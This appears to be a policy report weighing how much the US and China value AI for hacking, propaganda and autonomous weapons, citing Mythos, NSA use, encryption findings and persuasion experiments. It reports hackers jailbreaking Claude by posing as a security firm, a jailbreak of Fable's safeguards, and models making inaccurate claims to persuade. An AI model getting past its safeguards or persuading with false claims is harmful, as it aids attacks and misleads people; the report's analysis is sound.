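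US Cyber Command is testing commercial models and building systems that let its operators switch between them. Its first AI officer, Novotny, said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) that this flexibility extends to models developed outside the United States. Losing one supplier would therefore not hurt the command much, but a halt on all frontier training would.

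The budget law that Congress passed in July 2025 set aside $1 billion for offensive cyber operations to strengthen the military command responsible for the Pacific, including China. In November 2025, Forbes reported that Cyber Command had signed a contract worth up to $12.6 million with Twenty, a start-up that promises to automate attacks on hundreds of targets at once. The national cyber strategy that the White House published in March 2026 openly lists offensive operations among the ways of changing adversaries' behaviour. These figures exclude the classified budget of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications, and probably has more use for a hacking model than anyone else in the US government.

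### How Washington handled Mythos

The NSA was using Mythos Preview by April 2026, the month Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had moved in February to cut Anthropic off and was arguing in court that the company's tools threatened national security. The department must want the model badly if one of its own agencies was using it despite that argument.

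By June, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos for attack as well as defence. According to a Financial Times account based on anonymous sources, about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency (relayed in Tom's Hardware, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). They were helping officials use the model and build custom applications (Curry, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, from the same account). The reported justification was that America's adversaries would surely be using such tools too, which is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the network break-in example.

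Anthropic was trying to get the world's software repaired before rivals had models like Mythos Preview. It expected many of them to have such models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. In early June it expanded Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Mythos Preview with defenders, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them suppliers of power, water or health care. It would not yet release Mythos-level skills to everyone, because it had no safeguards good enough to prevent misuse and knew of no other developer that did.

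Anthropic then released Fable 5, a public model with safeguards on its hacking abilities, alongside the more capable Mythos 5. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. The company could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department.

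The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood it to be a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. According to the statement, the demonstration the company reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

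Some reports tied the order to fears that a Chinese-linked group might use the jailbreak to gain access to Mythos. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes that motive as unconfirmed and mentions speculation that Washington lifted the controls because foreign rivals might gain ground while the model was unavailable. The controls ended on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

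The government was willing to close down a leading company's best product overnight to keep hacking skills from foreigners, which is evidence of fear. But the order only restricted who could have the capability, much as the reworded cyber line would, and it lasted less than three weeks. It did not forbid American agencies to use Mythos or tell Anthropic to stop training its successor.

### What Chinese hackers have been after

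The American case against China rests mainly on two campaigns. In February 2024, the United States and its allies accused a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon of hiding in American communications, energy, transport and water networks, in some cases for at least five years. They concluded, partly because the targets had little value for ordinary spying, that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. Salt Typhoon, another group that Washington ties to the Chinese state, broke into telephone companies and collected call records. It also reached systems the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps and targeted the phones of Donald Trump and his running mate during the 2024 election campaign. By August 2025, the FBI had identified at least 200 American victims and activity in 80 countries.

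Neither campaign is known to have depended on AI. But both suggest that Beijing highly values the kind of access AI could help it get, since a government that maintains secret access to water systems for years presumably has plans for it. Documents leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a Chinese contractor, showed that police and intelligence offices bought hacking services from private companies. Those offices would find a model that could do more of this work attractive.

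In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in espionage attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each campaign. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards partly by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences.

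The model was also unreliable. Its output sometimes included passwords that didn't work, or "secrets" that were already public, so people still had to check the results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to confirm its account. If the account is right, though, Chinese state hackers were willing to use an American service whose operator could watch and record what they did, which suggests that they thought the help was worth a considerable risk. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* cites this campaign and the NSA's tests of Mythos as reasons why it is hard for either country to call for restraint.

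China denies hacking other countries. In 2024, its national virus response centre published reports claiming that American agencies had invented the story of the Volt Typhoon intrusions and that the real culprit was a criminal ransomware group. The Wall Street Journal later reported that, at a private meeting in Geneva that December, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as an indirect admission, though the remarks were ambiguous.

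China also accuses the United States of hacking. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people they said were NSA agents who had attacked the Asian Winter Games. In October, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps the official time that Chinese banks, power companies and telephone networks depend on. Outsiders can't verify most of this. The charges are at least plausible, because the NSA exists to study targets like foreign infrastructure, and they reflect much the same fear that Volt Typhoon caused in Washington.

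### One discovery, two uses

Fear of these capabilities has grown quickly. In June 2026, allied intelligence agencies warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems might be months away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. More than 100 companies gave a similar warning about hospitals and water plants, reported in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of the signatories sell the models or the defences, so they had an interest in being heard. But AI agents had already broken into real outside systems during tests that summer, and Washington soon proposed monitoring AI-directed attacks together with Beijing.

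Researchers then discovered weaknesses in encryption that an intelligence agency might want to keep for itself but its own government needed to fix. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that on 2 December the NSA and two other American cyber offices announced that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting encryption in current use. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, cites a New York Times report that the weakness is in elliptic curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, private messages, banking apps and cryptocurrency wallets.

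The companies have not broken this encryption, but according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, they think they plausibly could with enough computing power. Whoever broke it first might be able to read messages that the senders thought were safe, including old ones. The NSA warned that adversaries were "already collecting encrypted information" in the hope of decrypting it later, and the NSA is presumably doing the same.

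But the same mathematics protects Americans, and replacing it takes years. A presidential order from June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange encryption keys, until 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 for everything else. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own changeover forward to the first half of 2027. In Britain, about 70% of internet traffic already has the newer protection. Even so, much traffic will stay exposed for some time in every country that has been slow to switch.

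The governments' response served both defence and eavesdropping. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards, sooner than the companies had expected. The warning makes eavesdropping harder, because Chinese ministries can also read it and change their own encryption. But nobody in government has said publicly which algorithms are weak. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but said he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it and that it would remain "the domain of national security" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). That suggests little risk to bank accounts, but people targeted by foreign intelligence services may still be vulnerable.

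Washington also reportedly tried to stop the companies from finding more. Two sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request, in a report that The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. One source said Anthropic had held back since October, and Google's work came to a near standstill in November. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the agency has disputed reports that it asked for a pause. But some kind of pause probably took place, because Axios and the New York Times also reported such requests, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the government was right to make decisions about this research.

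If it did, the American government slowed its own companies' work on a dangerous capability without first getting a promise from China. That is more restraint than Bessent's remark about not being able to pause suggests. However, the pause covered one line of research, not the training of new models, and the agency asking for it is America's main code-breaker. The agency may have asked because it feared China would steal the work, a fear VandeHei reports among intelligence officials, or because it wanted to be the only one with the knowledge.

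The rules that the NSA is now considering could also serve both defense and offense. They would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic research, limit what customers could do with commercial models, and give the agency a "first look" at important findings. A first look would help the NSA protect American networks, but it would also give the agency time to exploit a weakness before anyone repairs it. Under a comparable Chinese rule, in force since 2021, companies must report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Western analysts suspect that China's intelligence services then see the reports.

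Anthropic seems to keep its methods secret once an attack affects systems in use. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a newer signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. The December findings did, and the company withheld the methods. Any responsible researcher might do the same, but as a result governments learn first about the discoveries most useful to them.

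People disagree about how long such a secret can last. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one critic as saying there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The companies make a similar point in their statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If they are right, the advantage of holding the secret will shrink quickly while the danger remains.

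The United States continued offensive hacking even after foreign hackers used one of its own tools in damaging attacks. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an attack tool that the NSA had kept for years. North Korean hackers used it that May in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals and computers in about 150 countries. Russian hackers used it a month later in NotPetya, which cost companies around the world billions of dollars. Afterwards, the US government published rules for deciding which software flaws to disclose and, in 2018, gave Cyber Command more freedom to attack.

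### Whether restraint has ever held

The US and China came closest to limiting hacking in September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced a promise. Neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to its companies. The agreement also set up ministerial talks and a hotline for cybercrime, but it did not restrict spying for national security.

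This omission was deliberate. That summer, the United States had learned that hackers, probably Chinese, had stolen government personnel records on more than 21 million people. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said he almost had to salute them, and admitted that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same given the chance. Washington wanted to ban only the kind of theft it said it didn't commit, so it gave up very little by making the promise. Beijing had more to give up, and agreed while the Obama administration was threatening sanctions.

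For a while, Chinese theft seemed to fall. FireEye, a security company, reported in June 2016 that break-ins by China-based groups had dropped by about 90% in two years. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, after the United States indicted five Chinese officers and while Xi was reorganising his armed forces. Thirteen groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. Some of the reported drop may also reflect hackers getting better at hiding, since FireEye could count only the intrusions it found.

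The restraint, whatever its cause, did not last. In November 2018, during the trade war, Rob Joyce of the NSA said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement, though he thought thefts were still less frequent than before it. The next month, the United States charged two Chinese hackers with a long campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and American and British officials called the campaign a breach of the agreement. The episode offers some hope for a cyber trigger, because pressure may have persuaded Beijing to cut back on something it valued. But the agreement required less than a halt on AI training would, and it began to fail within about three years.

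The United Nations norms are broader and weaker. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a voluntary norm that a state should not carry out or support cyber activity that breaches its international obligations and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure". On 23 December that year, the General Assembly called on all countries to follow the experts' recommendations. The same day, Russian hackers cut power to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers. UN member states have since endorsed the norms again.

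The United States and China have both tested the limits of this norm. Washington says Volt Typhoon was ready to damage infrastructure but had not yet done so, which the norm's wording arguably allows. In January 2026, Trump suggested that American "expertise" had turned off the lights in Caracas during the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. If a cyberattack did cut the power, whether it broke the norm depends partly on whether the raid was legal, which governments also dispute.

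### Why limits are hard to check

Spying and preparing an attack can look identical from inside the victim's network, because in both cases the intruder gets in, studies the system and tries to remain unnoticed. They differ in what the intruder plans to do next. American agencies inferred Volt Typhoon's purpose from its choice of targets, but this is harder with telephone networks like those Salt Typhoon entered, which are useful both for eavesdropping in peacetime and for disrupting communications in a war. A treaty that allows spying would therefore allow most preparation for an attack.

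The victim also has to work out who carried out the attack. Skilled hackers leave misleading clues, as Russian military intelligence did when it disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics and tried to make the attack look North Korean. The victim may have better evidence from its spies, but presenting it in public could expose them. Beijing and Washington can then each dismiss the other's accusations as unproven.

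AI could make attribution slightly easier or much harder, depending on who runs the model. Anthropic noticed the 2025 espionage campaign because the hackers were using its servers. A government that runs its own model, or a downloaded Chinese or American one, leaves no such record with an outside company. Under the 2015 agreement, private security firms could look for intrusions and businesses could notice when a competitor came out with their designs, but nobody outside an intelligence agency can see what the agency has trained a model to do.

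Showing inspectors a hacking tool would also spoil it, because their own country could repair the flaw and perhaps use the tool elsewhere.

The cryptography case suggests roughly how long a government could conceal that its companies had crossed a cyber threshold. VandeHei reports that the administration and the laboratories had been discussing their progress privately since the summer. The news outlet The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI had paused work on possible cryptographic breakthroughs, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, and Washington announced the discoveries two days later. Under a halt triggered by capabilities, training might have had to stop during those months of private discussion, and China would have had to find out through its spies or a press leak.

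### What would show that fear had overtaken value

Much of the fear shown so far is of someone else having AI for cyber operations, which doesn't stop a government from wanting its own. A government that couldn't monitor its rival would give up the capability only if it feared accidents and criminals more than it valued having it.

Governments warn about AI cyberattacks while expanding their own programmes, so changes to budgets and disclosure rules would be better evidence than speeches that either state wants these tools less. Washington would be giving up something it could have used if Cyber Command's AI budget moved from attack to repair, or if the NSA had to report every flaw its models found to the people who could fix it. The equivalent in China would be a law that sent reports of flaws to software makers without letting the security services see them first.

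Beijing could also withdraw from the American water and power networks that Volt Typhoon is accused of entering. Defenders could partly check this themselves by watching whether the intruders they knew about came back. They would never be sure they had found every intruder, but Beijing would still lose access that took years to build.

In June 2026, the US government cut off foreigners' access to a model because of what it could do to computer networks. The equivalent test for Washington is whether it will, for the same reason, take the next model like Mythos away from the NSA or stop a company from training a better one. Either step would show that the government fears such models more than it values them.

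## How much both states want AI for influence operations

Both governments also run influence operations, which are covert or misleading campaigns to change what people in other countries believe or do. Propagandists rarely know whether they have changed anyone's mind, whereas a spy agency knows a hack has worked because it has the files. AI's value for influence operations therefore depends first on whether it can persuade people at all.

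### What AI can do in a conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults each chatted with one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a control group, a conversation with a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points. Conversations moved opinion 41 to 52% more than a written message from the same model, and more than a third of GPT-4o's conversational effect remained a month later.

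The models persuaded people mainly by making factual claims, which may not all have been true. Telling a model to fill the conversation with evidence worked best of the eight strategies, and was 27% more effective than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its later training did. The team estimated that ten times more computing power would add about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The team also trained a version of GPT-4o to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose replies for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as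 that of an older version of GPT-4o.

That is awkward for a training halt. If these estimates still hold, stopping the next tenfold increase in computing power would prevent only a small gain in persuasion, and a propaganda office could get a larger one by retraining a model it already had. (The extension to a halt is an inference.)

Methods that made the models more persuasive usually also made them less accurate. About 62% of the March GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to rely on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Combining the most effective methods moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had started out opposed, but nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have caused the gains, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that has to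 make two dozen claims in a few minutes runs out of true ones.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature the same month, reported tests on real elections. Models argued for one of the two leading candidates in the American election of 2024 or the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. A model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved about 10 points, more than video adverts usually achieve.

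AI now outdoes skilled humans at persuasion, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. AI beat them by 4.6 points. After coaching against that AI, the debaters could tie with it only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. AI's advantage seems to come from producing a lot of relevant material almost instantly, which also makes it cheap to run.

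### Why the effect shrinks outside a survey

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics, usually for pay. Those in the election study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Outside such experiments, most people can ignore a propagandist.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the best test of AI persuasion in ordinary use. In the study, 3,160 Americans first spent four weeks getting used to a purpose-built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation, given to another group at the end, moved it by 0.36. On the question of a $1,500 monthly payment, the quiet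 arguments shifted 1% of people and the open conversation shifted 21%.

The average effect of a campaign is roughly

share of people reached × effect on each person reached

and both parts were small. The secret instruction raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by about 51 percentage points, and the estimated effect on those people was 0.068 standard deviations. Four in ten people in the stealth group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions to bring it up. Those who did usually got a passing mention instead of a sustained argument. People whose habits led to more such mentions were no more persuaded, and users rated the chatbot as more biased.

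A determined government could try harder than Velez and colleagues, who kept their chatbot restrained and did not train it to persuade. They note that even a small effect could matter in a close election. But a foreign government usually lacks the control they had over the chatbot. It has to approach people through fake accounts, where it can choose the subject but can't make anyone reply.

### What Beijing is preparing

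Chinese military writers call this field "cognitive domain operations". They treat an opponent's perceptions and will as targets, like ports or airfields, and hope to weaken resistance before any fighting starts. AI suits this plan because it removes the shortage of people who can write convincingly in a foreign language. According to a 2024 RAND study, Li Bicheng, a researcher with ties to the Chinese military, was already describing in 2019 how AI could run fake accounts that post and argue by themselves.

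Documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company, are better evidence than military essays, which don't show that anyone has built such a system. Researchers at Vanderbilt University found 399 pages of these documents and made them public in 2025. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the company claimed to have worked for Chinese intelligence and the military. Its main product is a "GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System" (The Online Citizen, *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan*, 2026). The researchers say that GoLaxy has run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan. It also reportedly compiled profiles of more than 2,000 American political and thought leaders (GovConExec, *China Using AI Firms for Sophisticated Propaganda Campaigns*).

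GoLaxy denied to the New York Times that it had built a network of fake accounts, and Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government directly controls the company. Companies also exaggerate to win customers, but a firm that advertises propaganda software to security agencies presumably thinks they want it. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), private companies are a normal part of Chinese censorship and propaganda, and the Communist Party began using them because it thought its own institutions could not manage online opinion alone.

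### What Washington has done and asked for

The United States has also run covert campaigns. Reuters reported in March 2024 that Donald Trump authorised the CIA in 2019 to use fake online identities to spread negative stories about Xi Jinping's government.

That June, Reuters revealed that the Pentagon had used fake social media accounts from 2020 until mid-2021 to tell Filipinos that Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines could not be trusted. Reuters identified at least 300 such accounts on Twitter. The campaign later spread to Central Asia and the Middle East, where some posts told Muslims that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin. A senior defence official confirmed that the military had disparaged China's vaccine. American officers were responding partly to Chinese claims that the United States had brought the virus to Wuhan, so each side could regard its own campaign as self-defence.

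American special forces have since looked for AI that could do this kind of work. In 2024, The Intercept published a request from the Joint Special Operations Command for technology to create convincing fake people online, complete with pictures and video. In 2025, it published a wish list from the wider Special Operations Command that included teams of AI agents to increase the scale of influence operations. The military reasoned that online debate moves too fast for its staff to keep up. Neither document proves that anyone delivered a working system, but the military was requesting much the same thing as GoLaxy was selling.

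### How well the operations have worked

Technology companies that remove fake accounts have mostly found that few real people paid attention to them. When Google took down a large pro-Chinese network's YouTube channels in 2022, most had no subscribers. Meta removed more than 7,700 Facebook accounts linked to the same network in 2023 and found little interest from real people.

American operators did little better. In 2022, researchers at Graphika and Stanford studied fake accounts that promoted American interests and found that most of their posts got no more than a handful of likes or shares. Meta later linked the accounts to people associated with the US military.

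By 2025, AI had not obviously made influence operations more effective. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its models. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of impact. Microsoft caught a Chinese group using AI-generated material before Taiwan's election in January 2024, but Taiwanese voters still chose Lai Ching-te, the candidate Beijing most disliked. In 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas. They interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, more than most earlier networks managed, but none of their posts went viral.

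These reports probably understate the danger somewhat, because companies can report only the operations they catch, and likes are a poor measure of belief. The Vanderbilt researchers concede that earlier operations aimed at American presidential elections probably had limited impact. But they argue in an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that AI can now slip propaganda into everyday discussion unnoticed. The companies' reports would miss a campaign that did this well, so their figures can't show how great the danger is.

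For now, AI looks much less valuable to governments for propaganda than for hacking. They may keep using it for propaganda anyway, because it makes an influence campaign cheap enough to try even if it will probably fail.

### Why shared fear may not lead to a halt

Beijing fears that foreign ideas might threaten Communist Party rule. It blocks most large foreign social networks, and its 2023 rules on generative AI forbid content inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. American officials worry most about foreign influence on elections, especially since Russia's 2016 campaign. Both governments therefore have reasons to want the other's persuasion tools restricted.

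Washington has been inconsistent about the threat of foreign influence operations. In 2025, the Trump administration disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and closed the State Department's counter-disinformation office, which it accused of censoring Americans. A government that closes its own defences against these operations is unlikely to stop training frontier models because of them. China's censorship already gives it some protection from American campaigns, so Beijing would gain less from a halt than its rhetoric suggests.

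The two governments also fear different things. In 2011, China, Russia and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct at the United Nations asking countries to curb information that "undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability". The United States and its allies saw this as an excuse for censorship. Under such a rule, an accurate American broadcast about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 could count as an attack.

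A narrower definition would not help much. Researchers at Google DeepMind distinguish manipulation, which gets around a person's ability to reason, from rational persuasion, which offers evidence. The Tiananmen broadcast would count as rational persuasion, but Beijing would still object to it. AI persuades best by piling up factual claims, so a ban on manipulation could miss much of the persuasion that works. The First Amendment would also make it hard for an American government to restrict accurate political argument at home.

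Each side also has its own messaging to protect, so each would want a definition that covered the other's campaigns but not its own. China pays for state media abroad and urges its diplomats to "tell China's story well". The United States has broadcast to other countries since the Second World War, although the Trump administration cut those services heavily in 2025.

Even with an agreed definition, halting all frontier training would be a large sacrifice to prevent slightly better propaganda. The two governments might instead agree not to interfere in each other's elections, or to label AI-generated posts, although neither promise would be easy to check.

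### How persuasion left and re-entered company frameworks

For about 16 months from December 2023, OpenAI had a rule close to a persuasion trigger. Its first safety framework tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and models that act autonomously. If a model was still rated "critical" after safeguards, the company would not develop it further. For persuasion, "critical" meant roughly that the model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

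In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion as a tracked category. The company now tracked only capabilities that could plausibly cause severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). The danger also had to be measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria, but did not go through them one by one. It also thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and continued to investigate influence operations.

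Fortune (2025) reported that Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was "definitely not okay" with the change, partly because similar frameworks at other laboratories had never included persuasion. The criticism has some force, because a slow change in what millions of people believe could do great damage without producing a death toll, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm would exclude it.

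Google DeepMind did the opposite that September, when it added the threshold for harmful manipulation. Under the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and severe harm could reasonably result. The company calls this exploratory. A model that reached the threshold would need safeguards before outside release and security for its files, but development could continue without the release safeguards, and reaching the threshold would not trigger a halt.

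OpenAI took up the subject again on 28 May 2026, when it published a second framework to meet Californian and European legal requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference. It sets three levels of danger for hacking but none for manipulation, because OpenAI thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them before. That may be right for a company watching its own customers, but such monitoring doesn't help with a government that runs its own model.

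### What a usable trigger would measure

Inspectors could not judge how persuasive a model is just by counting its manipulative tricks. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In conversations about public policy, the model used tricks such as appeals to fear in 30.3% of its replies when told to use them and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal, but it was no more successful with the extra tricks. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less persuasion.

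Automated tests can also fail to show what a model could do if a government trained it differently. In *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour, models with strong general abilities tended to score higher, but GPT-5.4 was an exception, possibly because its developer trained it not to manipulate. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for things like radicalisation, but a government with its own copy of a model could train away those refusals.

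A usable test would therefore need real people, randomly assigned, and a version of the model trained to be as persuasive as possible. Models are already more persuasive than human experts in written conversation, so a treaty that used human experts as the threshold would halt training as soon as it took effect. A better threshold would be the new model's gain in persuasiveness over the best model already available, since a halt could prevent only that gain. Inspectors would also want to know how long the effect lasts and how many people a real campaign could reach.

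Measuring reach takes long enough that a laboratory might finish training the model first. The stealth experiment ran for 12 weeks. Inspectors could use quick surveys as a warning and reserve field trials for models that did unusually well, but they would then have to decide whether training could continue during the trials. Most existing experiments also test one chatbot talking to one person, while GoLaxy's documents and the American requests involve large numbers of fake people, who could make an opinion look popular without winning any argument.

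A test in one country would not be enough either. Akbulut and colleagues found that results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, and they tested nobody in China. To find out whether a model endangered China, someone would have to try to change Chinese citizens' political views and share the results with American inspectors. The Chinese government might allow this on a harmless subject, but not on the subjects it fears.

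## How much both states want battlefield autonomy

Battlefield autonomy has by far the largest published budget of the contested capabilities. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which looks for the best drone technology and works to integrate it. The group had previously received roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). US Cyber Command's latest request for AI was $138 million. Drones cost more to produce than software, so the gap exaggerates how much more Washington wants autonomy than hacking, and Congress may not fund the full request. Even so, the US government is unlikely to want to stop work on autonomy when it has proposed multiplying the group's budget by about 240 in one year.

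### Cheap drones and the software that directs them

DAWG absorbed Replicator, a programme the Pentagon started in 2023 to field thousands of expendable drones, largely to offset China's advantage in numbers. The Pentagon's fiscal 2025 request for Replicator was $500 million, according to the military news site Task & Purpose. An opinion piece in Defense One (2026) attributes Replicator's failure to drones that had persistent technical faults and worked badly with existing command systems.

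The Pentagon is also buying simpler drones in bulk. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes a first order of 30,000 one-way attack drones from 12 companies at $5,000 each. Later orders are planned to rise to 150,000 drones from five companies, with the price falling to $2,300 each.

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to run all this under a four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt, rather than for any one type of drone. The command is due to start work by 1 October 2027. According to a memo obtained by Vincent and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), Hegseth can delegate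 his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the necessary law. The memo includes "winning the cost exchange" in the command's mission, which means destroying expensive equipment with cheap machines.

The case for letting drones do more by themselves also comes from Ukraine, where drones fly about 80% of strike missions on both sides. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, explains that one small attack drone can occupy three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander. The pilot also needs a constant radio link, and most drones fall or drift away once the enemy jams it. A drone that found its own way and its own target would need fewer people and no link. Nobody has fielded one that does the whole job, though Russia's V2U comes closest. Ukrainian forces routinely use narrower functions, such as software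 that recognises targets.

CSIS distinguishes this autonomy aboard the drone from autonomy in the software that directs the whole force. Such software combines reports from many sensors, assigns targets and keeps track of thousands of machines. It could eventually decide what to strike, with the drones only carrying out its choices. The Pentagon's rules define an autonomous weapon by what it does, not what it is made of, so CSIS argues that the directing software should count as one too.

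### Maven in the war on Iran

The closest American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, from the software company Palantir, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. The Pentagon made it a formal, continuing programme in March 2026.

By then Maven was in heavy use. In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February, it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is one target every 86 seconds. If 20 officers had shared the approvals around the clock, each would have had just under half an hour per target. The military is paying for this speed, which also leaves people less time to catch mistakes.

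One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. People disagree about how far AI was to blame. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. Palantir says no evidence points to its software, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

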